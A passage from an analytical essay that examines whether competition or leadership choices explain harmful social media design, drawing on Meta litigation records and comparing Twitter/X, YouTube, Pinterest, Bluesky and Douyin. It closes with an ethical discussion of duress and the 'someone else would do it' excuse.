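Instagram shows how many likes a post has, and teenagers told Meta's researchers that they felt bad when other people's posts got more than theirs. Meta tested hiding the like counts in an experiment called Project Daisy. One version hid them on everyone's posts except the user's own, and the other left them visible on very popular accounts. In its complaint against Meta, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) alleges that both versions reduced negative comparison with other people, and that the benefit grew over time. In October 2020 the researchers recommended hiding the counts. Meta instead cut the team's funding, and in May 2021 it offered hidden counts as a setting that users had to switch on.

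The Massachusetts complaint does not name who made the decision. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had promoted the idea on television, and employees complained that he had "all but promised" it. In FindLaw's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, a federal judge summarised the states' allegation that the project got "stuck in a political war" among Meta's leaders. The internal reasons for the decision included "non-trivial revenue impacts" and conflict with goals for time spent and retention. Publicly, Meta said that some people found the change annoying and that it hadn't helped as much as the company had hoped. Neither the complaint nor the judge's summary mentions a rival.

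Internal figures from August 2021 give some support to both sides. When users had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did, compared with 35% who left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The default made nearly a fiftyfold difference, and Meta's researchers had predicted that an optional setting would achieve little. But the same figures imply that about 65% of users turned the counts back on, which fits Meta's claim that many users disliked the change.

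Meta's other public reason is harder to check. Massachusetts calls the improvement statistically significant but doesn't say how large it was, and even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a test on a very large number of people. Neither reason explains why Meta didn't hide the counts by default for teenagers alone, as its own researchers had urged. In the 2026 settlement, Meta agreed to remove the counts from teenagers' own posts.

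### Cosmetic-surgery filters

The dispute over filters is the best-documented case of one person overruling his colleagues. In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, Meta's vice-president of product design, asked senior colleagues to ban camera effects that imitate plastic surgery, which the company had already banned temporarily. Everyone who replied supported her until Andrew Bosworth, who later became chief technology officer, wrote that Zuckerberg might want to review the plan because he questioned whether the filters did real harm.

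Stewart's colleagues then argued more strongly for a ban. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, wrote that teenage girls were by far the main users of the filters and that outside experts were almost unanimous about the danger. Vishal Shah, Instagram's vice-president of product, favoured a ban even though he expected it to affect usage. Staff prepared a paper for Zuckerberg that described consultations with 21 independent experts. In April 2020, the meeting to discuss it was cancelled the day before it was due to take place, and Zuckerberg rejected the ban by email. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but thought it was wrong.

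Massachusetts calls the remark about data false, but whether it was depends on what counts as data. The staff paper relied on expert opinion and academic research, and the complaint does not describe any experiment that measured how these filters affected Instagram's users. Someone could reasonably find the evidence incomplete, but Zuckerberg was choosing between two risks, and he treated the uncertainty as a reason to keep the filters. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little'* reports that he also dismissed the ban as paternalistic.

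Massachusetts quotes nobody saying that users would leave for Snapchat or another app if Instagram banned the filters. At trial in 2026, Zuckerberg denied that Instagram offers cosmetic-surgery-style filters, according to Good Morning America. The state had alleged that such filters were still available in October 2023, and the settlement requires Meta to disable them for teenagers.

Zuckerberg was also slow to answer requests for more staff to work on wellbeing. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice-president of global affairs, told him the company was not on track to deal with bullying, self-harm or compulsive use. Mosseri wrote to a colleague that October that he was "really worried" about the lack of progress. Clegg tried again in November and then scaled down his request, but Susan Li, a senior finance executive, replied that staffing was too constrained. The recorded reason is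 a limited budget, which every company has, but Meta's leaders decided which teams got the money.

### Time-spent targets and teen growth

In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified for nearly eight hours in Los Angeles, in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who had joined Instagram at nine. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury an email in which Zuckerberg set out to increase time spent on the company's apps by 12% over three years. Good Morning America dates the email to 2016. Zuckerberg accepted that the company once had such goals but said "we changed that".

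The 2018 ranking change partly supports him. Zuckerberg gave managers a new goal and told the public to expect people to spend less time on Facebook. But the new goal was another kind of engagement. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for almost 15 years and is now suing the company for discrimination, told Bansal that internal growth goals often still meant more time, more engagement and more visits a day (*Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, 2026).

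Meta treated teenage users as a priority for years. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, quotes Mosseri's deposition to show that Zuckerberg wanted teenagers' time to be the top goal for 2017. A 2018 document estimated that losing teenage users would cost about $12 billion. In 2024, staff still described new teenage users as "mission critical" to Instagram.

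Some of this planning concerned children too young to have an account. In 2017 staff told Zuckerberg that under-13s "will be critical for increasing the rate of acquisition when users turn 13", according to Maryland Matters. According to an estimate in another document, more than four million under-13s were on Instagram in 2015. Zuckerberg testified that many children lie about their age, that Meta's methods of finding them had improved, and that he regretted not making progress sooner.

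Meta's staff had studied compulsive use by then. In 2017 a data science intern surveyed 1,300 Facebook users and estimated that nearly 200,000 people could be called addicted. The intern asked to discuss this with Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's feed. Mosseri said in his deposition that he couldn't meet every intern who contacted him. In a later survey, 56% of teenagers on Instagram said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media, but only 14% said Instagram made this worse.

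Rivals do appear in the records on teenage users. After TikTok's American launch, Meta's staff described the loss of teenage growth as "an existential threat", and one witness said competition was clearly a reason for building Reels quickly. Meta made more than 100 changes to Reels in the first half of 2021, and its staff judged that 17 had weakened protections against harmful content. They did not test whether the changes were more dangerous in combination. A witness said this later became a problem.

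This is the strongest support for the competition explanation in Meta's internal records. It is more credible because it comes from the plaintiffs, who were trying to show that Meta had been reckless and gained nothing by giving it an excuse. But competition explains why Meta hurried better than it explains why safeguards were missing. A company in a hurry can still assign people to check for harm, unless every delay would lose it users. The school districts' brief contains no estimate of that loss.

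Facebook had behaved similarly before TikTok arrived. In early 2016 employees rushed to release live video, which Zuckerberg saw as a way to catch up with teenagers. He warned that notifying parents or teachers would probably "ruin the product from the start". People later used live video to broadcast suicides, and a former vice-president testified that Facebook had put growth ahead of thinking through how people might misuse it.

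### Records from TikTok, Snap and YouTube

If competition or the business model is responsible, companies with different leaders should have similar internal records, though the similarity won't show which of the two is responsible. The school districts' lawyers quote a TikTok document that links compulsive use to "a slew of negative mental effects" and calls it "rampant". Snap's staff wrote that for people with a "Snapchat addiction", the app "dominates their life". YouTube wanted more habitual users and saw Shorts, its short-video feed, as its main attraction for teenagers. Its staff noted growing concern that too much screen time was harming teenagers' development.

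These quotations suggest that all four companies wanted young people's attention and had heard about the risks. They are much less useful for explaining particular decisions, because most are a sentence or less and don't show what anyone proposed or who refused it. Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) concludes that the companies set out to addict children. Tech Oversight is a campaign group, and its conclusion goes further than the quotations, because a company can want teenagers to use its app every day without wanting them to be unable to stop.

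### Haugen, Béjar and the founder's votes

Haugen's explanation includes both Facebook's incentives and personal responsibility. When she went public in October 2021, she said that nobody at Facebook was malevolent but that its incentives were misaligned, because the company makes more money when people consume more. Two days later she told a Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg held more than 55% of the voting shares and that nobody could hold him accountable but himself. These statements are consistent, because bad incentives can explain why every team proposes designs that raise engagement, while the chief executive can still decide how much engagement to give up.

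Fortune (2021) reported that another former employee had described Zuckerberg's power over the company as dictatorial. That power comes from Meta's two classes of shares. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, while the class that Zuckerberg mostly owns carries ten, so he has a majority of the votes with a much smaller share of the company's value. Other shareholders can't replace the board without his consent.

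Rosenquist and colleagues expected managers to adopt addictive designs under pressure from boards and shareholders. An ordinary chief executive who gave up 2% of revenue to protect teenagers might lose the job, but Zuckerberg would not. In 2018 he told investors and the public that time on Facebook would fall, a risk that few heads of public companies could take so safely.

Shareholders still have some influence because they can sell their shares. A lower share price reduces Zuckerberg's wealth and makes it harder to attract staff whom Meta pays partly in shares. Zuckerberg's voting control doesn't prevent teenagers from leaving for TikTok. His control therefore weakens the claim that investors forced Meta's decisions much more than it weakens the claim that rivals did.

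Arturo Béjar's testimony puts less emphasis on Zuckerberg. Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to work on safety. As the states' first witness in a federal trial in Oakland in August 2026, he said that engineers had good ideas for protecting young users from content about eating disorders, but that after review each idea was "whittled down to a little pebble", according to Newsday's *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026). If he is right, many refusals happened in stages, and the records would not show a single veto.

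Béjar's account is harder to fit into either explanation. Replacing one reviewer might change little if every reviewer is accountable for meeting the same engagement targets. But executives set those targets, and they could have held reviewers accountable for harm too.

### Meta's replies and the limits of the records

Meta's main reply is that its opponents quote selectively. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, testifying in Los Angeles, repeatedly accused Lanier of mischaracterising his statements. In Oakland, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt accepted that some teenagers struggle to manage their time, but argued that the states were mostly objecting to how Meta had made improvements.

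Some of the quotations need more context than they usually get. The remark that "IG is a drug", which the school districts' lawyers quote more than once, comes from a chat between two researchers and was not a company finding. The states also contrast two figures for bullying on Instagram in 2021. Meta publicly estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05–0.06% of views, while 28.3% of users in an internal survey had witnessed bullying in the past week. These figures could both be true. If one view in 2,000 contains bullying, someone who sees 650 posts in a week has about a 28% chance of seeing some. Still, the figure Meta published is much less useful to a parent than the survey figure.

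Meta also points to its spending, and said in 2021 that it had spent $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. That money probably paid for a great deal of useful moderation, but it doesn't show that Meta's leaders were willing to lose engagement, which was the main risk of banning a filter or hiding a number. Those changes cost almost nothing to implement.

Meta's third reply is that its products did not cause the harms. When the ranking change became public, a spokesman said that American political divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that nobody seriously disputes that Meta sought engagement, and that the hard part is proving that this injured particular people. The internal research doesn't settle whether it did. According to court filings described in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social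 media harm, US court filings allege*, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, but they knew they had given it up and may have expected to feel better. Still, what executives had reason to believe at the time matters more for judging their decisions than what researchers could later prove.

Many of the exhibits remain partly sealed, so outsiders can't read the messages around a striking line. The Oakland trial might have helped, because jurors expected to hear from Zuckerberg and other executives, but Meta settled eight days after the trial opened, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

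The reasons people record may also differ from their real ones. Staff deciding whether the angry-face reaction should count for 0 or 0.5 points asked the communications team which would be more "externally defendable". In another case, researchers proposed an audit of features such as autoplay and endless scroll, and a related document listed the chance to "preempt any regulations" among the benefits, according to Egypt Independent. Someone who cares about users may write about public relations because that argument persuades executives, and an executive who cares about revenue may write about user demand for a similar reason.

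Most of these records don't mention rivals, but staff may still have been thinking about them. "Retention", for example, can mean keeping users from leaving for Snapchat. But Meta's staff wrote with alarm about TikTok when it was taking their teenage users, so if fear of a competitor had decided the argument over filters, someone in that long exchange would probably have mentioned it.

The most serious bias in these records is that rejected proposals are more visible than accepted ones, because lawyers look for safeguards that executives refused and have little use for those they approved. The records can therefore show that Meta's leaders sometimes chose engagement over safety, but not how often they did the opposite.

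### Which decisions would have survived other decision-makers

The replacement test is biased when applied to these records, because a rejected proposal usually becomes public when somebody inside the company argued for it in writing, and that person then looks like an obvious replacement who would have decided differently. Stewart, for example, might have seen the filters another way if she had been responsible for Instagram's growth. Despite this bias, the records cover seven decisions well enough to judge them.

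Other leaders would probably have made three of these decisions too. Almost any management would have reacted to falling engagement in 2017, though not necessarily by giving 30 points to a long comment. All four companies pursued teenage users, under different leaders. Anyone running Meta in 2020 would have wanted to respond quickly to TikTok, though some would have taken more care over the safeguards.

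A different decision-maker would probably not have vetoed the filter ban. The executives responsible for Instagram's policy and products had both backed it, though one of them expected it to reduce usage, and no one recorded a competitive reason for refusing it.

The other three are less certain, but each seems to have depended on who was deciding. Meta's leaders were divided over like counts, so a different balance among them could have made hidden counts the default, at least for teenagers. Clegg and Mosseri both wanted more work on wellbeing, and either might have funded it if he had controlled the budget. Zuckerberg personally set the condition that stopped Stepanov's proposal, and Facebook adopted a narrower version of the idea the following year with Zuckerberg still in charge. All four of the doubtful or failed cases were decisions to refuse a particular safeguard, while the three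 that survive were decisions to pursue growth.

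## Platforms that chose differently under similar pressure

We can only guess whether a different manager would have banned Instagram's filters, but we can compare Instagram with companies that did have different managers. If competition determined the design of feeds, companies that depend on the same people's attention would build very similar feeds, and a new owner would change little.

Differences between companies are easy to misread, because Pinterest may have a calmer feed than X either because its managers care more about calm or because it loses less revenue by having a calm feed. Changes within one company are usually more informative, since its users and source of income stay roughly the same when its leaders or their goals change.

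### Twitter under Elon Musk

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and fired many of its top executives. The main feed still ranked posts by predicted engagement, but Musk soon used his power as owner to change the results. In February 2023, his tweet about the Super Bowl got about 9.1 million impressions, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to demand answers. His deputies had told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix his engagement, and about 80 people worked on it. By the next afternoon, they had boosted his posts by a factor of 1,000 and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed.

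Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called the story "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee". But he had also asked users to be patient while the company adjusted the algorithm, and Platformer found that the boost stayed in place at a lower level. If Platformer's account is right, one man changed what millions of people saw within a day, for a reason unrelated to rivals. Many users had blocked or muted him, so showing them more of his posts probably didn't help the company compete for their time. Self-promotion is a different problem from compulsive use or hostility, though, and the episode doesn't show whether an owner could afford a calmer feed.

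The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that hostility rose after the takeover. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed a sample of users who had posted hateful tweets and found that their rate of hate speech rose after the purchase. Musk had said that views of hate speech fell below their earlier level after a brief spike, but he didn't explain how he had measured them. Both claims could be true, because the audit counted what people posted and Musk was describing what people saw. Musk had also wanted to reduce bots, but the audit found that accounts looked more like bots after the takeover, so an owner's wishes don't always determine the result.

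*Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement with posts by contentious accounts rose after Musk bought Twitter, and rose more than it did for ordinary users. Contentious accounts that bought the verification badge Musk had put on sale got no detectable extra engagement from it. The paper's preferred explanation is that Musk's public support for looser moderation encouraged these accounts' audience, though it doesn't rule out a bias in the ranking. If that explanation is right, a change of owner can alter what circulates on a platform without any change to the ranking.

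Twitter, now X, did badly as a business under Musk. Its advertising revenue fell by about two-thirds, from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kirkland (2026) in *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz*. Advertising revenue recovered by $116 million between 2024 and 2025, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*, but in the latest quarter it was $83 million lower than a year earlier. X still has about 550 million users, according to Social Media Today, so it lost advertisers much faster than users.

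Nobody can say how much of this loss came from the feed, because Musk also cut staff, loosened moderation and quarrelled with advertisers in public. Still, advertisers gave X a strong commercial reason to be more careful about hostile content, and Musk resisted at a cost larger than almost any researchers have estimated for a calmer feed. Market pressure therefore didn't dictate his decisions. Musk folded X into his AI company, xAI, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. The unit that holds X and xAI took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, which Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) describes as about a third less than Twitter alone used to make. Few managers could have done the same, because a chief executive answerable to ordinary shareholders would probably have lost the job long before then.

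Musk also planned to make X less dependent on advertising, which would have been a useful test of the business-model explanation. According to Techdirt, he aimed to bring advertising below half of revenue by 2028 and to have 69 million paying subscribers by 2025. X had about 6.3 million in March 2026, according to SpaceX's filing, so it never came close to providing that test.

Some of the largest known changes to X's ranking came under the same owner. For example, X cut the weight of a reply by more than half between March 2023 and August 2026. The change of owner therefore doesn't explain every difference between Twitter in 2021 and X in 2026.

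### YouTube's three changes of direction

YouTube changed its ranking repeatedly under the same owner. Cunningham and colleagues report that when it moved in 2012 from ranking by clicks alone to ranking by clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first but more people kept coming back in the long run. The change made misleading thumbnails less profitable, but it showed little restraint, since YouTube's managers also set a target that year of a billion hours of viewing a day. For a viewer who can't stop watching, a system that rewards long sessions may be worse than one that rewards clicks. YouTube had no close rival like TikTok in 2012, so the target looks more like a result of its business model than a response to competition.

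YouTube later added a measure of whether viewers thought their time was well spent. It asks a sample of viewers to rate videos, trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in ranking. The questions are hard to write because people rarely give less than four out of five. One YouTube survey therefore offered "not good" and then four grades of praise, ending in "absolutely outstanding".

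The predictions of survey answers are also weak. One company at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. A ranking system could give such a signal a large weight and still rank mostly by clicks and viewing time. Five of the seven companies at the workshop used surveys about individual posts, so YouTube's choice was close to normal practice. Several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with users staying longer, but they had published no clear evidence of this. If they are right, competition may have encouraged companies to use surveys.

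In January 2019, YouTube began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. This was its best-known act of restraint. Its examples of such videos were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them or subscribe to the channels that made them. By December, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, the company had made more than 30 changes, and Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

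This is a large fall in exposure, if YouTube's classification and figures are sound, but the company gave up very little to achieve it. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On 'Borderline' Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* reported that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of American watch time. If their share had been 0.5% and half of that came from the recommendations in question, cutting that half by 70% would reduce total watch time by less than 0.2%, even if nobody watched anything else instead.

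YouTube's earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but the loss was later made up. Facebook did the reverse for some users, removing many of the quality scores from their ranking, mainly scores aimed at clickbait and at pages stuffed with advertisements. These users were slightly more active after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active after two years. Two companies with different managers thus found that this kind of restraint was good for business in the long run. YouTube's decision shows that its managers would accept a temporary loss of watch time, but not that they would accept a permanent one.

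When TikTok arrived, YouTube copied it with Shorts, an endless feed of short videos. This was compatible with YouTube's earlier decision to demote borderline videos, because demotion restricted what people saw, while Shorts affected how long they watched. Neither decision has held YouTube back commercially. Its advertising revenue was $10.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about 15% more than a year earlier.

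### Pinterest's choice of signals

Among large platforms, Pinterest has most openly presented itself as an alternative to engagement ranking. Bill Ready, who became chief executive in 2022, has said that the company moved away from rewarding viewing time and towards rewarding deliberate acts such as saving a post for later. In a workshop paper written with Cunningham and others, two Pinterest employees argued that platforms should make more use of quality scores and surveys.

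Pinterest does differ from other companies, but less than it might seem, because saving a post is also engagement. *Demystifying Core Ranking in Pinterest Image Search* (2018) describes how engineers trained the company's search ranking on clicks, saves and close-up views. They tried hundreds of ways to combine separate models for each action and found none that improved the ranking without reducing some kind of engagement, so somebody had to decide which actions mattered most. Giving saves more weight than viewing time is one such decision, and it probably favours kitchens and recipes over street fights, which people watch but seldom save.

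Public evidence of how this affected users is limited, and it is hard to separate the effect of the ranking from what people come to Pinterest to do. The company has done well commercially, reporting 600 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and revenue growth of 17%, to $1.05 billion. It has more users than X, so it is hardly a niche platform in size.

Pinterest may still serve a niche purpose. People often open it to plan a wedding or choose a sofa, and advertisers will pay to reach somebody who is about to buy something. Saving a post is a good sign of that intention, so the signal that is better for users may also be more profitable. A company whose users come to follow the news or pass the time has no equivalent signal. LinkedIn, which people use for their careers, similarly favours posts that it predicts will share "knowledge and advice". Ready may have had considerable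 influence, but putting him in charge of TikTok would not give its users a reason to save things.

### User-chosen feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a short-post network much like Twitter, lets its users help decide how posts are selected. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), which sets out the company's reasoning, attributes the problem to opaque, centrally controlled algorithms that put engagement above everything else, rather than to algorithms as such. Bluesky offers some feeds of its own, and since 2023 anyone has been able to write a rule for selecting posts and publish it as a feed for others to use.

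Bluesky users have made many feeds. *Bluesky* (2024), an early study of the network, counted 39,639. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302. Of these, 49,069 had at least one subscriber, with a median of three, and 121 had more than 1,000. Bluesky doesn't reveal who reads a feed, so the researchers counted people who had "liked" it as subscribers, which must have missed many readers. But the low count is consistent with other platforms, where usually only a few per cent of users touch the ranking controls. One estimate put the share of Twitter users who opted out of its algorithmic feed at between 1% and 10%.

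Zhou and colleagues' interviews with 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools help explain why these feeds haven't displaced the big companies' ranking. Most of the feeds select posts by matching keywords. Their creators work unpaid, often pay for their own servers, and lack the detailed data on users' behaviour that Bluesky holds. One creator compared the job to a librarian's, keeping the place tidy and the visitors quiet. That may well make a pleasant feed, but a hobbyist with a list of keywords can't offer the personal selection that TikTok has led people to expect.

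Letting users choose their feeds doesn't guarantee less outrage either. When Brady's team built feeds for Bluesky users, the one that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed more outrage than a chronological feed. An open market in feeds can supply harmful designs as easily as safe ones, and whether people pick the safe ones depends on their self-control and awareness, which are also concerns in the economic models.

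Bluesky remains small. Dina's *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities* (2026) reports that it had 44.8 million registered users in June 2026, when growth had slowed and it was turning towards group chats and communities. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) counted only 2.74 million active accounts in one week that November. Karpf's *Bluesky is a record store* (2026) compares the network to a shop that a few people love long after its heyday, and cites a fall in daily activity over the previous year.

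Bluesky's small size is weak evidence that user-chosen feeds keep a platform small, because it started about seventeen years after Twitter and without the politicians and newspapers that people wanted to follow, many of which stayed on X. Karpf attributes the migration to Bluesky mainly to dislike of Musk, which suggests that feed design had little to do with the arrivals and perhaps not much to do with the departures. Bluesky also grew without selling advertisements, so it has not yet shown that its approach can pay for itself.

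### Douyin and TikTok

The Chinese company ByteDance created both Douyin and TikTok, but the two apps have operated under different rules. In September 2021, ByteDance put Douyin users under 14 who had registered with their real names into a youth mode that limited them to 40 minutes a day, blocked access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and showed them material such as science experiments and museum exhibits. Chinese regulators had been pressing short-video companies to offer youth modes since 2019, and a stricter law on protecting minors had taken effect that June.

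TikTok, which doesn't operate in China, waited until March 2023 to give users under 18 a daily limit of 60 minutes. Teenagers could pass it by entering a passcode, so it was much closer to a reminder. Internal figures made public through Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok showed that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day with the tool.

ByteDance restrained its product most where a government required it to. It could build stronger restrictions for Douyin, so engineering didn't prevent it from doing the same for TikTok. Indifference among its managers doesn't explain the whole difference either, since ByteDance was responsible for both apps. American law had a similar effect for the youngest users, for whom TikTok built a restricted version after a 2019 settlement with the FTC.

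The competition explanation predicts this pattern, because Chinese regulators pressed Douyin's rivals too, and a child who reached the limit on one app couldn't count on finding a looser limit on another. The business-model explanation predicts it equally well, because on that view a company that sells attention will give up children's time only when the law requires it, whether or not it has rivals. To tell the two explanations apart, a government would have to impose the limit on Douyin alone, and then on all its competitors.

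The benefit of Douyin's youth mode to children is uncertain. A child can avoid it by borrowing a parent's phone, and time away from Douyin may go to games or television. ByteDance probably lost little money from the change, because children under 14 have little to spend and the company left adults' feeds on Douyin alone. Its total revenue reportedly passed $43 billion in the first quarter of 2025, slightly more than Meta's.

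### Room for whom, and to do what

The large platforms agree more about the basic method than these cases suggest. Instagram and Twitter both switched from chronological feeds to ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than everyone else. A loss of that size would worry almost any owner, even one without rivals, and Musk kept the method when he took over Twitter. Within that method, companies with different leaders have made different decisions about which signals to count, what to demote and whose posts to promote.

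Those decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition leaves managers no choice, but much weaker evidence about a typical company, because the people who made them had unusual advantages. Musk could cover his losses, YouTube belonged to one of the richest companies in the world, and Pinterest's users came to plan purchases. A mid-sized company that depends on teenagers' spare time, as Snap does, might lose far more money by making the same decisions.

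Failures are also easy to overlook. Suppose twenty companies tried a gentler feed and seventeen closed or gave it up. An observer who looked only at companies still known for restraint would find the other three and conclude that the strategy was workable. The cases here attract attention because they are unusual, and five cases couldn't show how often platforms are free to choose differently, even if we understood each one perfectly. A better study would follow every large platform over a decade, record when each adopted or dropped specific safeguards, and check whether platforms dropped more of them after a strong rival appeared.

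YouTube demoted particular videos, Pinterest changed which actions it rewarded, and Bluesky let users choose their own rules, but all of these changes could leave people using the app as much as before. Only Douyin's youth mode sharply limited the time young people could spend, and ByteDance introduced it under pressure from the state. The lawsuits against Meta centre on compulsive use by teenagers, and none of these companies is an example of a large platform that chose to give up much of its users' time to reduce that harm.

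## Whether competitive pressure excuses companies and their staff

Even if every large platform would lose users by running a calmer feed, the people who keep the harmful one could still be to blame. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath describes a 1994 epidemic of lead poisoning in Hungary. Some paprika makers had added ground-up old paint, much of it lead-based, to improve the spice's colour, and competitors copied them to keep their customers. The practice was so common that officials ordered shops across the country to remove all their paprika. Competition explains why the practice spread, and replacing one manufacturer would have changed little, but hardly anyone would call the manufacturers blameless.

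People can also cause harm without deserving much blame. Facebook's staff chose the 2018 formula that rewarded angry comments, but there is no record that anyone foresaw that effect before the launch. Blame depends on what people knew or should have found out, and on what else they could reasonably have done.

People who say "We had to match TikTok" could be offering a justification or an excuse. They could mean that the decision was right in the circumstances, or that it was wrong but they deserve less blame because of the competitive pressure.

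### What a company must stand to lose

Duress is the usual model for excusing people under pressure. We would blame a bank clerk who opened the safe to avoid losing a bonus, but not one who opened it at gunpoint, because in that case the threat is grave, the clerk has no reasonable way out, and losing the money is less serious than losing a life.

Competitive pressure rarely leaves companies with no choice. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they didn't choose their options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a decision, and we can judge it only by asking what alternatives were realistically available. For example, regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending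 on safety. Meta may have had to respond quickly to TikTok, but that doesn't show that it had to weaken protections against harmful content.

The excuse is strongest for a company that would go out of business if it showed restraint. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes clothing subcontractors that operate at the edge of solvency while larger companies press them for lower prices. If a subcontractor pays for better ventilation, it may lose its orders to a cheaper factory. A company whose small app depends on teenagers' spare time could make a similar argument.

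Competitive pressure would be harder for Meta to use as an excuse than for a smaller company. Most experiments on less hostile feeds suggest losses that a company of Meta's size could survive, though none tested a feed designed to reduce compulsive use.

The threat of bankruptcy doesn't excuse everything. A paprika maker facing ruin would still have no excuse for poisoning customers. The loss a company avoids has to be large in proportion to the harm it causes. A company might therefore be excused for keeping a mildly irritating feed to save 5% of its revenue, but not for continuing to recommend children's accounts to predatory adults.

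Pressure also can't excuse the people who created it. An executive who sets a target for time spent can't use the target as an excuse, but a subordinate sometimes can. The Twitter engineers who boosted Elon Musk's posts in 2023, reportedly after his deputies threatened all their jobs, were closer to acting under duress than Musk was. This is especially true of any whose right to stay in the country depended on the job, since they couldn't simply resign and look for another.

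### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better not to pursue the research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would do it. An engineer whose manager wants replies to count for more in the ranking could say the same, since a colleague could quickly make the change instead.

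Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for each possible replacement, so nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else had been ready to step in. This is a good answer to an engineer who denies responsibility afterwards, but it doesn't show that refusing would have achieved anything.

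Refusing may achieve more than it seems to. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, discusses "spirals", in which one person's choice influences other people's. Suppose the new weight would add 10 million hours a year of use that people later regret. Delaying the change by a week would prevent about 190,000 of those hours. If refusing has a 2% chance of prompting a review that stops the change, it prevents 200,000 hours a year on average. But if the manager simply reassigns the task and nobody asks why, the engineer may lose their job without achieving anything.

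Refusing can also make things worse if the person who takes over cares less about users. Anna Stepanov's proposal to soften Facebook's formula reached Mark Zuckerberg because she was working on the problem inside the company. Her example is a good defence of staying to argue for a safer feed, but it doesn't excuse an engineer who makes every change without comment.

Companies have their own version of the argument. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) models competing companies whose owners care about both profit and social harm. When customers prefer the harmful product, a rival's bad conduct puts pressure on a company because its customers are more likely to leave. It also gives an owner who cares about harm a reason to win customers back from the worse rival, even by offering some of the harmful features that drew them there. For example, an executive might sincerely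 think it better for teenagers to watch Reels than TikTok.

The argument that teenagers would otherwise be on TikTok justifies Reels only if Reels is less harmful and teenagers are choosing between the two. When researchers paid adults to use Instagram less, only about a tenth of the time they gave up went to TikTok. The share may be higher among teenagers.

Dewatripont and Tirole's main result is that competition need not weaken companies' ethics. When prices can move freely, competition makes customers easier to lose, but it also lowers prices, so each customer is worth less. In their model, the two effects cancel exactly. If prices are fixed, only the first effect remains, and competition makes companies behave worse when customers reward the harmful choice. They mention apps as an example of nearly fixed prices.

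Social media companies already charge users nothing, so they can't compete by cutting prices. They can show fewer advertisements, but users respond only weakly to that, so competition may well push companies to lower their ethical standards. In another version of the model, intense competition forces even the most scrupulous companies down to the standards of the least scrupulous profit-making rival, because they can't cover their costs otherwise. This is the best theoretical case for excusing a company, but it doesn't apply to one with large profits.

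### Many small contributions

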